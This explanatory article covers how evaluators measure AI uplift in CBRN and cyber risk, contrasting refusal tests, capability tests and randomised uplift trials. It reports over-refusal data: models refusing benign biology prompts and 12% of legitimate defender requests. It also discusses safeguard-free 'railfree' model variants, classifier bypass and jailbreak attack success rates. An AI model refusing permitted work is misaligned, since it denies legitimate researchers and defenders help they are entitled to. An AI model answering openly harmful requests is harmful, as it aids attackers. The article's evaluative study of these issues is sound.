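# Uplift and policy compliance in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber evaluations of AI models

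## What uplift is, and how it differs from refusal and capability

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than the same kind of person can without it. The term is used mostly in safety testing for severe misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers run these tests before or soon after a model's release to judge how much more harm people could do with it.

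Evaluators use several kinds of test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the results tend to be grouped together as "safety" even though the tests measure different things. A model may refuse almost every dangerous request and still help a great deal through the few it answers. It may also answer every request without helping anyone.

### The decision behind the tests

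Developers run these tests to decide whether they can release a model and which safeguards it needs. Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). The Frontier Model Forum's report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual practice among that industry body's member companies. A developer first sets a threshold, a level of capability or uplift at which it will add safeguards or restrict release. It then tests the model as thoroughly as the case seems to require. For a model well behind the frontier, comparing its benchmark scores with those of an older model the company has already judged safe may be enough. The company tests a stronger model on particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks. If the model has all of those skills, the company may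 ask people to work through a simulated threat scenario, some with the model and some without.

The wording of the thresholds matters here, because it fixes what the tests have to find out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws one line at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a level called High. For biology and chemistry, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and the company must then add security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse. "Counterfactual" means measured against what would have happened otherwise. Both phrases are about a person who has the model and the same person without it, so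 a count of refusals can't settle whether a model has crossed either line. (The full thresholds, and the odd baselines that come with them, need a longer look later on.)

Refusals can block harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so a developer has reason to measure uplift rather than block every biology question. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too many harmless requests, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The company had to judge which answers would help a dangerous person and which would only help a student. The evidence for such judgements is often incomplete. Based on test results and expert assessments, OpenAI has announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", Critical being the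 level above High. This means the tests did not exclude the capability, which is weaker than showing that it exists.

### Three questions about one model

Evaluators use a policy compliance test to check whether a model's answers follow its developer's rules, usually by sending it prohibited requests and counting how many it refuses.

A capability test measures what a model can do by itself. The cheapest kind is a static question-answer test, which has a fixed set of questions with known answers and involves no user.

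Uplift is how much further a user gets with a model than without it. To measure it, evaluators need to compare users, or people who can stand in for them, with and without access to the model. In a 2025 explainer, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the contrast between capability and uplift as "is the model capable?" against "is the model useful?". It adds that a model can be useful in two ways, by letting people do a bad thing faster or more easily, or by letting them do a worse thing than they could have managed before. A success rate on one fixed task will reflect whether the model makes that task easier, but it can completely miss whether the model lets people do something worse.

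An example with invented numbers and a harmless task shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a developer has forbidden its models to help with cryptic crosswords, and evaluators give people one hard crossword and an hour to finish it. With a dictionary and a search engine, 10% of people finish. That figure is the baseline, which measures what people achieve with the tools they would have without the model under test, most often the internet.

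Model A answers all 100 crossword questions it is asked, which breaks the developer's rules every time. Most of its answers are wrong or repeat the dictionary, and 12% of its users finish the puzzle. Model B refuses 95 of 100 requests, but its five answers happen to explain how this setter's clues work, which is where people were stuck, and 40% of its users finish.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
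| Requests refused | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Success without the model | 10% | 10% |
| Success with the model | 12% | 40% |
| Difference | 2 points | 30 points |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 4 |

Anyone who ranked the two by refusals would release B and hold back A, and would have it backwards. The reason is that a refusal rate gives every request the same weight, while help is lumpy: one good answer at the sticking point can be worth more than ninety-five pleasantries. (Real refusal tests have further problems of their own, which the next section takes up.)

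Capability is a third measure. Suppose model B, with its refusals removed, attempts the crossword 100 times on its own and finishes 70 times. Users of the original model reached only 40%, partly because it refused most of their requests and partly because people misread or ignore good advice. Evaluators do build versions with refusals removed, which the Frontier Model Forum calls low-refusal models. The argument for them is that safety training hides abilities that a motivated person might still be able to use. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which version the participants had. A trial of the version on sale measures what the product adds with its safeguards working, while a trial of a low-refusal version measures what it could add without them.

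Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found something close to model A in practice. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, they put realistic attackers' questions to the leading models of the day and found "high compliance rates but moderate accuracy". (Here "compliance" means doing what the user asked, which is nearly the opposite of complying with the developer's policy. Both uses are common.) They judged the resulting risk moderate. As an example of capability without visible effect, they note that language models could write good phishing emails by 2023, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Writing the email may never have been the hard part, though slow adoption could also explain the figures, as they acknowledge. Their evidence is about models that are now several generations old, but the difference between being able to write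 a phishing email and making the attacker better off applies to newer models too.

### The uplift ratio and the three conditions

The most explicit attempt to turn uplift into a number comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They define *harmful capability uplift* as the extra harm a person becomes able to do by using a frontier model, over and above what that person could do with conventional tools. Their measure is

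U = HAI / H

where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI and H is the performance of people working without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well. Model A scores 1.2 and model B scores 4.

When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio U is undefined. Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite in this case and flag a "novel capability", meaning that the model has enabled someone to do what they could not do at all without it. They say this calls for the closest scrutiny. That seems right in principle, but in a real trial the true unaided success rate may be above zero even if nobody in the sample succeeds. If none of 20 people finishes the crossword unaided, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (at that rate, a group of 20 would have no successes roughly one time in twenty). One lucky success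 among 20 people with the model would then make U infinite on very little evidence.

They ask for at least three conditions in any study:

- People alone, with search engines, documentation and whatever else they would normally have.
- The AI alone, on the same tasks.
- People with the AI, through the kind of interface they would really use.

The first and last conditions are needed to calculate U. The AI-alone condition shows where the gain comes from. If people with the model do as well as the model does by itself, they may just be copying out its answer. A second ratio tests whether the pairing achieves something neither side could alone, by dividing HAI by the larger of H and the AI's own score. Model B with its refusals removed scored 70% and its users 40%, so this ratio is about 0.57, meaning the users did worse with the model than it did by itself. (The comparison is a little unfair,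 as the users had the version that refuses.) For safety purposes, a ratio below 1 is something of a warning, because users who learned to handle the model better, or who simply interfered less, would do more than the trial recorded. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is one of the trials with all three conditions, plus a group of experts for comparison.

The ratio U is easy to read and has no units, but it only makes sense on a scale with a real zero. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that having no units makes it comparable across tasks and studies, but they go too far when they extend this to comparing a study that scored accuracy with one that scored quality on a subjective scale. If graders mark plans from 1 to 10 and the average rises from 2 to 4, U is 2. If the same scale ran from 0 to 9, the average would rise from 1 to 3 and U would be 3. Success rates don't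 have this problem, but many uplift studies score plans with rubrics.

An uplift ratio can also be 1 or lower. In the table of public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled in January 2026, the ratios run from 0.94 to 2.5. The 0.94 is for people who did slightly worse with a model than without one, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement, while "treatment effect" would leave the direction open. The objection is fair, but "uplift" remains in common use.

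### When ratio and difference disagree

In two more invented results, one group's success rate rises from 1% to 5% and another's rises from 40% to 60%. The first group gained far more by ratio (5 versus 1.5), but the second gained more by subtraction (20 percentage points versus 4). Out of 1,000 attempts by each group, the model adds 40 successes in the first and 200 in the second.

Both ways of counting are valid, but estimating how many additional successes there will be, and how bad they are, also requires the number of people at each starting level. If 10,000 people with a 1% chance would try and only 100 people with a 40% chance, the weak group accounts for 400 extra successes and the strong group for 20. If the group sizes were swapped, the strong group would account for most of the extra successes. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes analysts combining uplift with the number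 of potential actors, how likely they are to pursue harm and their chances in real conditions. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add severity. States and similarly well-resourced groups may gain little in relative terms because they start high, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they have specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced laboratories.

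The baseline also limits how high the ratio can go. A group that starts at 40% can reach at most 100%, so its ratio can't exceed 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues offer U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. No group with a baseline above 20% could meet that threshold, however much the model helped. The threshold suits novices (people with little or no training in the field) but would miss uplift to experts, who have advanced training. If studies publish H and HAI as well as U, readers can work out whichever comparison they need.

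### What a trial has to get right

An uplift study compares people who have access to the model with a control group who don't. In a randomised controlled trial, the researchers assign participants to the groups by chance. If participants could choose, keen and technically confident people might all pick the model, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model caused their better results. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance and by access to the model, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large the chance differences are likely to be. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields, 15 of which were randomised trials.

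Keeping a control group from using AI is harder than keeping one from taking a trial drug, because patients usually can't get the drug themselves, while anyone can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that participants may use chatbots after hours, that those who know each other may share information, and that ordinary search engines now include AI. The control group then gets some of the help it was supposed to go without, so the measured uplift tends to be smaller than the true uplift.

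A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit reasonably well with the data. By convention it is a 95% interval, from a procedure that captures the true value 95 times in 100. Suppose each crossword group has 50 people. With model B, 5 people finish in the control group and 20 in the model group. The interval for the difference runs from about 14 to 46 percentage points, so there is clearly uplift. The interval for the ratio runs from about 1.6 to 9.8, so a developer with a threshold of 5 still wouldn't know whether the model was above or below it. With model A the counts are 5 and 6, and the interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse to 14 points better. A press release might describe this as "no significant uplift", which by the usual convention means only that chance alone would produce a gap this large at least 5% of the time. The data are still quite compatible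 with a model that more than doubles the success rate.

The upper end of the interval is therefore often the most useful number in a null result. One laboratory trial of novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), reports it directly. Average uplift per task was probably modest, and the 95% bound excludes effects larger than 2.6-fold. (This is a Bayesian credible bound, which comes from a different calculation but does the same job here.)

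Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends mostly on how many people take part and how large the effect is. To have an 80% chance of detecting model B's increase from 10% to 40%, evaluators need roughly 30 people per group. For model A's increase from 10% to 12%, they need about 3,800 per group. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. Studies of that size can find large effects but will usually miss small ones, which is acceptable if evaluators disclose the limitation, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends. Researchers disagree about how much power to require. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95%, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions the whole approach,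 arguing that no study size is objectively optimal. It prefers to use such studies to learn how people and AI systems interact and how uplift arises, though it accepts that larger studies detect more.

Nobody can ethically run a trial in which people make weapons, so every study uses a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. The novice laboratory trial, for example, left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the steps separately without asking anyone to combine them. Success on the proxy overstates the danger if real attempts fail at those missing parts and a model can't help with them, but the proxy understates the danger if a model would have been especially useful there. Studies also recruit students and professionals, whose motives are very different from those of real attackers.

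Vaccaro and colleagues propose to check proxies by describing tasks along many dimensions, such as complexity and required expertise, and showing that uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. But their procedure also requires measuring uplift on the target task, which nobody is allowed to do for the targets that matter most. For those targets, the last step will remain an extrapolation from safe tasks to a dangerous one.

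### The argument for measuring uplift, premise by premise

The case for going to all this trouble, when refusal tests and question sets are so much cheaper, is short enough to write out:

1. The harm of concern is harm that people do, with the model as a tool.
2. People could do some of that harm without the model.
3. So the model's contribution is the difference between what people can do with it and what they can do without it, and a release decision should turn on that difference.

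There is good evidence that people try to use models for dangerous work. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". In biology, people still do most of the physical work, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* counts access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. The assumption that a person does part of the work is weaker in the cyber domain, where a model that can find and exploit a weakness from start to finish needs a person only to give the order. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a threshold for High cyber capability that describes a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" and doesn't mention a novice or an expert.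 Biology may move in the same direction, since Chan and colleagues describe tests in which a model's scripts successfully ran a laboratory robot. As the person contributes less, HAI gets closer to the model's own score, and a plain capability test becomes a better substitute for an uplift study.

Few people dispute that some of the harm could be done without the model, but they disagree about whether that means without this particular model or without any AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download, takes the narrow view that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already available elsewhere at low cost. It also says that most evaluations still don't make this kind of comparison systematically. But a baseline that moves with the market has a known flaw, which one of the experts in Paskov and colleagues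 called the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose four models come out in turn, each raising the success rate by a quarter over the one before. A rate that starts at 10% climbs to 12.5%, 15.6%, 19.5% and 24.4%. Each release looks minor compared with its predecessor, but together they more than double the rate. Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids this problem, but the result no longer shows what the latest release changed.

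Most of the difficulty is in drawing a conclusion about uplift, because the answer depends on what the model is compared with. If two companies release equally helpful models in the same week, each model adds nothing compared with a world that has the other, but either one accounts for the whole increase compared with a world that has neither. Both developers could report zero uplift in good faith even though their models together had caused the whole increase. Anthropic's policy treats this as a collective action problem, since the overall level of risk depends on what several developers do and no single company's restraint can fix it.

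An uplift trial measures the average difference AI makes to its participants, on a route to harm that the designers picked and with the AI skills people had at the time. But a release decision may depend on how much the model would help a rare, capable and patient person who takes another route two years later. One of the practitioners in Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others. These are reasons not to read too much into a single trial, and they apply at least as strongly to refusal counts and question sets, which involve no users.

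Even a perfect estimate of the difference would not settle whether to release a model, because it covers only the risks and not the benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of openly released models, but acknowledges that the framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions. The framework provides no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk, and it omits what society loses when a developer withholds a useful model.

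## What refusal tests show: BioTIER and the assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

Whoever writes a refusal test first has to decide which requests a model ought to refuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests AI models before their release, has done this for biology with a benchmark called BioTIER. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. A prompt went in only if the reviewers agreed on it after three rounds. (Several AI companies helped to pay for the work, though the funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis.)

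The prompts fall into three tiers, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sets out who should get an answer in each:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow band of the most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for everyone.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers real research that people could misuse. Models should refuse the general public but answer verified researchers.
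- Related Biology (144 prompts) is harmless, although many of its questions touch on subjects that sound dangerous. Models should always answer.

SecureBio calculates two scores from these. BioTIER-refuse is the percentage of the 398 prompts in the two riskier tiers that a model refuses, and BioTIER-permit is the percentage of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so a developer can't do well on both just by making a model refuse more or less often.

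Both scores assume the policy SecureBio recommends for the general public. A model version for verified researchers should answer all 149 dual-use prompts, so one that followed its policy perfectly would score only about 63% on BioTIER-refuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which tests a new model with BioTIER, describes it as measuring "refusal behavior under a specified policy for general users".

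### Marking the answers

SecureBio gave each model every prompt ten times, as a single question with no tools. Requests blocked by the developer's filter counted as refusals. Otherwise, three small models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. A partial answer, or one full of warnings, counted as an answer. A response that gave general background in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal. The three graders were unanimous about 96% of the time.

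Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and an answer that breaks the policy may still be useless. They therefore call BioTIER-refuse an upper bound on access to information, not a direct measure of uplift. The upper bound holds only for someone who asks one question and accepts the reply, because the test includes no long conversations, other languages or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

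Across 52 models from ten developers, BioTIER-refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score and also the lowest score on harmless prompts, at 76.3%.

A single theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, made up 42–45% of the hazardous prompts answered by the four strictest models, all versions of Claude. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. An overall refusal rate, even one of 95%, doesn't show this concentration. If an attacker would get stuck on that theme without help, these models resemble the crossword model that refused 95 requests and gave five very useful answers. A refusal test can identify the theme, but it can't measure how much the answers would help anyone.

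### The same model on different days

Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and the same grading.

| Model | BioTIER-refuse, May | BioTIER-refuse, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Three of the four changed by 12 points or more within weeks. In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, in the text of its replies. By July, a filter outside the model was responsible for nearly all of them, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter and may not have changed the model.

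SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal score fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. SecureBio traces both changes to the outer filters. Most other models' scores changed little.

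A refusal score should therefore be reported with a date. The score in a model card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) describes the product at launch, and its safeguards may be stricter or looser a few months later. Uplift trials of commercial models have the same problem, because the safeguards could change during a trial that lasts several weeks.

### Identical prompts, very different refusal rates

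BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the protein. The benign version uses a human protein with no safety flags, the borderline version uses a protein from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version uses one from the most tightly regulated organisms or toxins. In May 2026, they ran each of the 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models.

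Strict refusal rates, which leave out partial answers, ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. These are five of the models:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 points | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 points | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 points | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 points | 46.3% |
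| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0 points | 0.1% |

The difference column, known in statistics as Youden's J, shows how well a model distinguishes dual-use prompts from benign ones. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the highest refusal rate but a difference near zero, because it refuses nearly everything. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but has the largest difference. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many more prompts than version 4.6, but 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so nearly all the additional refusals were of benign prompts.

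This measure is better than a plain refusal rate, but it rests on the debatable assumption that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. Those prompts are framed as legitimate research, and a scientist designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on a treatment. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim and no research framing. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use prompts. The model could be lax, or its developer could have chosen to base refusals on stated intent instead of the organism named. Three models refused only about 1% of the openly harmful requests, which is much harder to defend.

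Partial answers also make the count harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial, hedged help on 64% of the dual-use prompts, and nine of the 18 frontier models did so on at least a tenth of them. Such a response might be a full procedure with a disclaimer attached or a polite diversion to something harmless, as Weidener and colleagues note, so someone has to read the responses to tell which.

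The spread from 0.1% to 94.6% shows that whether a person gets an answer depends heavily on which product they use. It also suggests that one company's strictness achieves little if a comparably able model elsewhere will answer. In BioTIER's panel, the most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. But the spread doesn't rank the models by danger, just as refusals didn't rank the two crossword models. Llama 3.3 70B is an old model whose answers may not be worth much, while Kimi K2.6 could give a very good answer to the one dual-use prompt in twenty that it doesn't refuse.

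### Attack success rates

Researchers often report this kind of result in reverse, as an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that got a forbidden answer from a model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the conditions under which two such rates can be compared, and found that published comparisons often don't meet them.

Some studies label prompts as harmful when they aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that another team had written as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering clearly broke the rules in one case, was borderline in seven and was plainly allowed in two. A model that correctly answers an allowed prompt gets a bad safety score for it.

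Success rates also depend on how many responses each method is allowed. One team gave its own method 392 responses and counted only the best, but gave the rival method a single response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). The team's higher success rate therefore didn't show that its method was better.

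Grader error is less obvious. Let *a* be the true rate of forbidden answers, *t* the share of them that the grader catches, and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate will be

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose two systems both give forbidden answers half the time, and a grader classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On system A, the grader catches 76% of the forbidden answers and wrongly flags 16% of the acceptable ones, so the measured rate of forbidden answers is 46%. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. B looks considerably more dangerous, although the true rate is 50% for both systems and the grader is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the grader's error rates separately for each system.

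BioTIER holds up fairly well against these criticisms. Experts reviewed the prompts, and SecureBio averages ten attempts for every model. Grader error could still distort comparisons between models, since three graders can agree and all be wrong. The error would have to be very large to produce a gap as wide as the one between 5.6% and 96.4%, but a small error could account for a difference of a few points.

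### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards

A model that refuses every request may still be capable of helping. To find out, evaluators need access to the same model without its safeguards, which OpenAI gave SecureBio before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one underlying model. Some had the full production safeguards. Another had the biology classifiers switched off, leaving only the refusals learned in training. A "railfree" variant had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods.

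SecureBio measured capability first. On its Virology Capabilities Test, a static question-answer test, the variant with the classifiers off scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. The model's score was about three points above that of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse than its predecessor on two other knowledge tests, so SecureBio saw no distinct step up in biological capability. These scores exclude any question the model refused. SecureBio points out that they measure the quality of the answers the model gives, not the help a user of the released product would get.

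One of the other tests consists of requests for help in defeating a biosecurity control. SecureBio used it to measure both capability and refusal.

| Variant | Learned refusals | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Present | Off | 100% |
| Production safeguards (three configurations) | Present | On | 100% |

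The railfree variant scored 69.8% on this task, so the model could do much of what the requests asked for. Testing only the production versions would have shown 100% refusal, without revealing this capability or which safeguard was responsible. The model's training alone produced a refusal rate of only 2.1%, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals. In earlier pre-release models from OpenAI, learned refusals alone had blocked every request. In some responses, the new model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. This lowers the direct risk, but SecureBio warns that the help could carry over to harmful material.

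SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then provided an updated variant, which refused every request with the classifiers off. On this task the change made no difference to ordinary users, whose requests the classifiers would have blocked anyway. The change matters if somebody gets past the classifiers, or if OpenAI switches them off for customers it trusts. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness.

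The 69.8% score measures capability, not uplift, and an earlier case shows how much the two can differ. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree variant of that model found an approach that worked against certain systems but "would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out in practice".

### Why developers should report both

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued that developers should publish test results from both before and after they apply safeguards. At the time, most companies reported only one or the other. Tests without safeguards show how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole it, while tests with them show whether the safeguards work. If a developer publishes only results with safeguards, its model may be safe merely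 because it is weak, and the same safeguards could be inadequate for a stronger next version.

The case study by Bowen and colleagues is still instructive, although the models it used are now long out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, so a capability test would have rated them about equal. When the questions were rewritten as openly dangerous requests, however, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied with fewer than 15%, but its knowledge score was only 55%. A refusal test would have rated it level with o1 and missed o1's greater knowledge. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to estimate capability from questions mild enough for the public models to answer. SecureBio's access to GPT-6.2 Astra removed that limitation.

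Cyber evaluators also test with safeguards off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". Readers who miss that sentence could easily think the results describe the public product. But a developer needs these capability results to know how strong its safeguards have to be. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI moved from being unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities to concluding that Astra had them, which meant stronger safeguards before release.

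Even "with safeguards" may cover several versions of a model. A verified researcher may get one that answers questions the public version refuses, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations cover these trusted-access programmes less consistently than the standard release. It also reports that methods, baselines and reporting formats still differ too much to compare developers easily.

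### What refusals cost legitimate users

In RefusalBench, the 19 models together refused 20% of the benign prompts. Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated research pipeline a refusal at any step stops the whole run, so a modest refusal rate per prompt can mean a high failure rate for a long task.

Models also refuse the wrong requests when the danger is hard to see. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Its paper, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, reports refusal rates of 7–74% on the routine tasks and 1–62% on the hazardous ones across 16 combinations of model and supporting software. Many of these combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. BioTIER's prompts state the dangerous question directly, which probably makes the danger easier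 for a model to recognise.

In the cyber domain, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 real requests, all legitimate, from students defending live computer systems in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but refusals were concentrated in the work where defenders most needed help. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

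These figures are a poor measure of how much refusals harm defenders, just as refusal rates on dangerous prompts are a poor measure of protection from attackers. Campbell counted refusals, not lost competitions or slower repairs, and a student who got a refusal may have asked again or used another tool.

### What refusal tests are good for

Refusal tests are quick and inexpensive to run. BioTIER's first round produced about 280,000 responses (542 prompts, ten times each, on 52 models), and software graded them. Anyone with access to the prompts can repeat the test, and SecureBio did so to detect a change in Claude Opus 5.5 within seven days. A trial with human participants would have taken far too long to detect it. Marshall and colleagues say that uplift studies are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of this kind.

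Refusal tests also measure the protection that users of the released model encounter, which a capability test on a railfree model leaves out. Uplift from a deployed model depends on both its capability and its safeguards. If the public version reliably refuses everything that matters on some route to harm, a user gets little or no uplift from it on that route, however capable the underlying model is. Refusals hardly matter if the model has nothing useful to offer.

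Multiplying a model's capability score by the share of requests it doesn't refuse would not reliably measure how much help it gives. A model with a capability score of 70% and a refusal rate of 90% would get 7%, but this calculation treats every request as equally valuable and ignores the fact that people who are refused can rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up.

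## The first controlled trials: RAND and OpenAI on biological planning

The first controlled trials of biological uplift used models from 2023, which newer ones have surpassed, so their figures don't show how much a current model adds. A team at RAND, the US research organisation that ran one of the trials, has since been exploring how AI agents lower the expertise a person needs, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The early trials matter historically because they introduced control groups to a debate that had lacked them, and because many people misread their results.

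### The MIT classroom exercise

The debate had relied heavily on demonstrations. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described an exercise in an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate-level training in science, spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The groups reported that the chatbots gave them relevant information about several stages of the process and refused only occasionally. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-capable agents "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

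The exercise could not show that the chatbots had made the difference, because no group attempted the same task with only a search engine. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices, and they had already heard experts discuss biological risk, so some of what they reported may not have depended on the chatbots at all. Soice and colleagues even remarked that the published laboratory instructions were detailed enough to leave little need for a chatbot to explain them. (Finding the right instructions might still be hard for a beginner.)

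They acknowledged this, calling the work a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records. The exercise did show that the chatbots available at the time would discuss the subject with non-scientists, which is a finding about policy compliance.

A follow-up study by some of the same researchers had the same gap. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* faulted it for making no comparison with information already on the internet. *Propaganda or Science*, a forum critique, examined the biological evidence cited in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open-source models. Apart from some statements by Anthropic, it traced all of that evidence to one experiment without a control group.

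### RAND's red-team study

RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) added the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report on a red-team study, in which people play the part of attackers. Their interim report of the same title (2023) had found that models could produce concerning text but had left open whether this text would help anyone in practice.

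The participants were 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They worked in 15 teams of three, called cells. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios.

The main comparison covered 12 of the cells. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet plus a model called LLM A, and one had the internet plus LLM B. Mouton and colleagues assigned the cells at random and did not identify the models. They aimed to give each cell a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. The participants were therefore not novices, but many were not specialists in bioterrorism.

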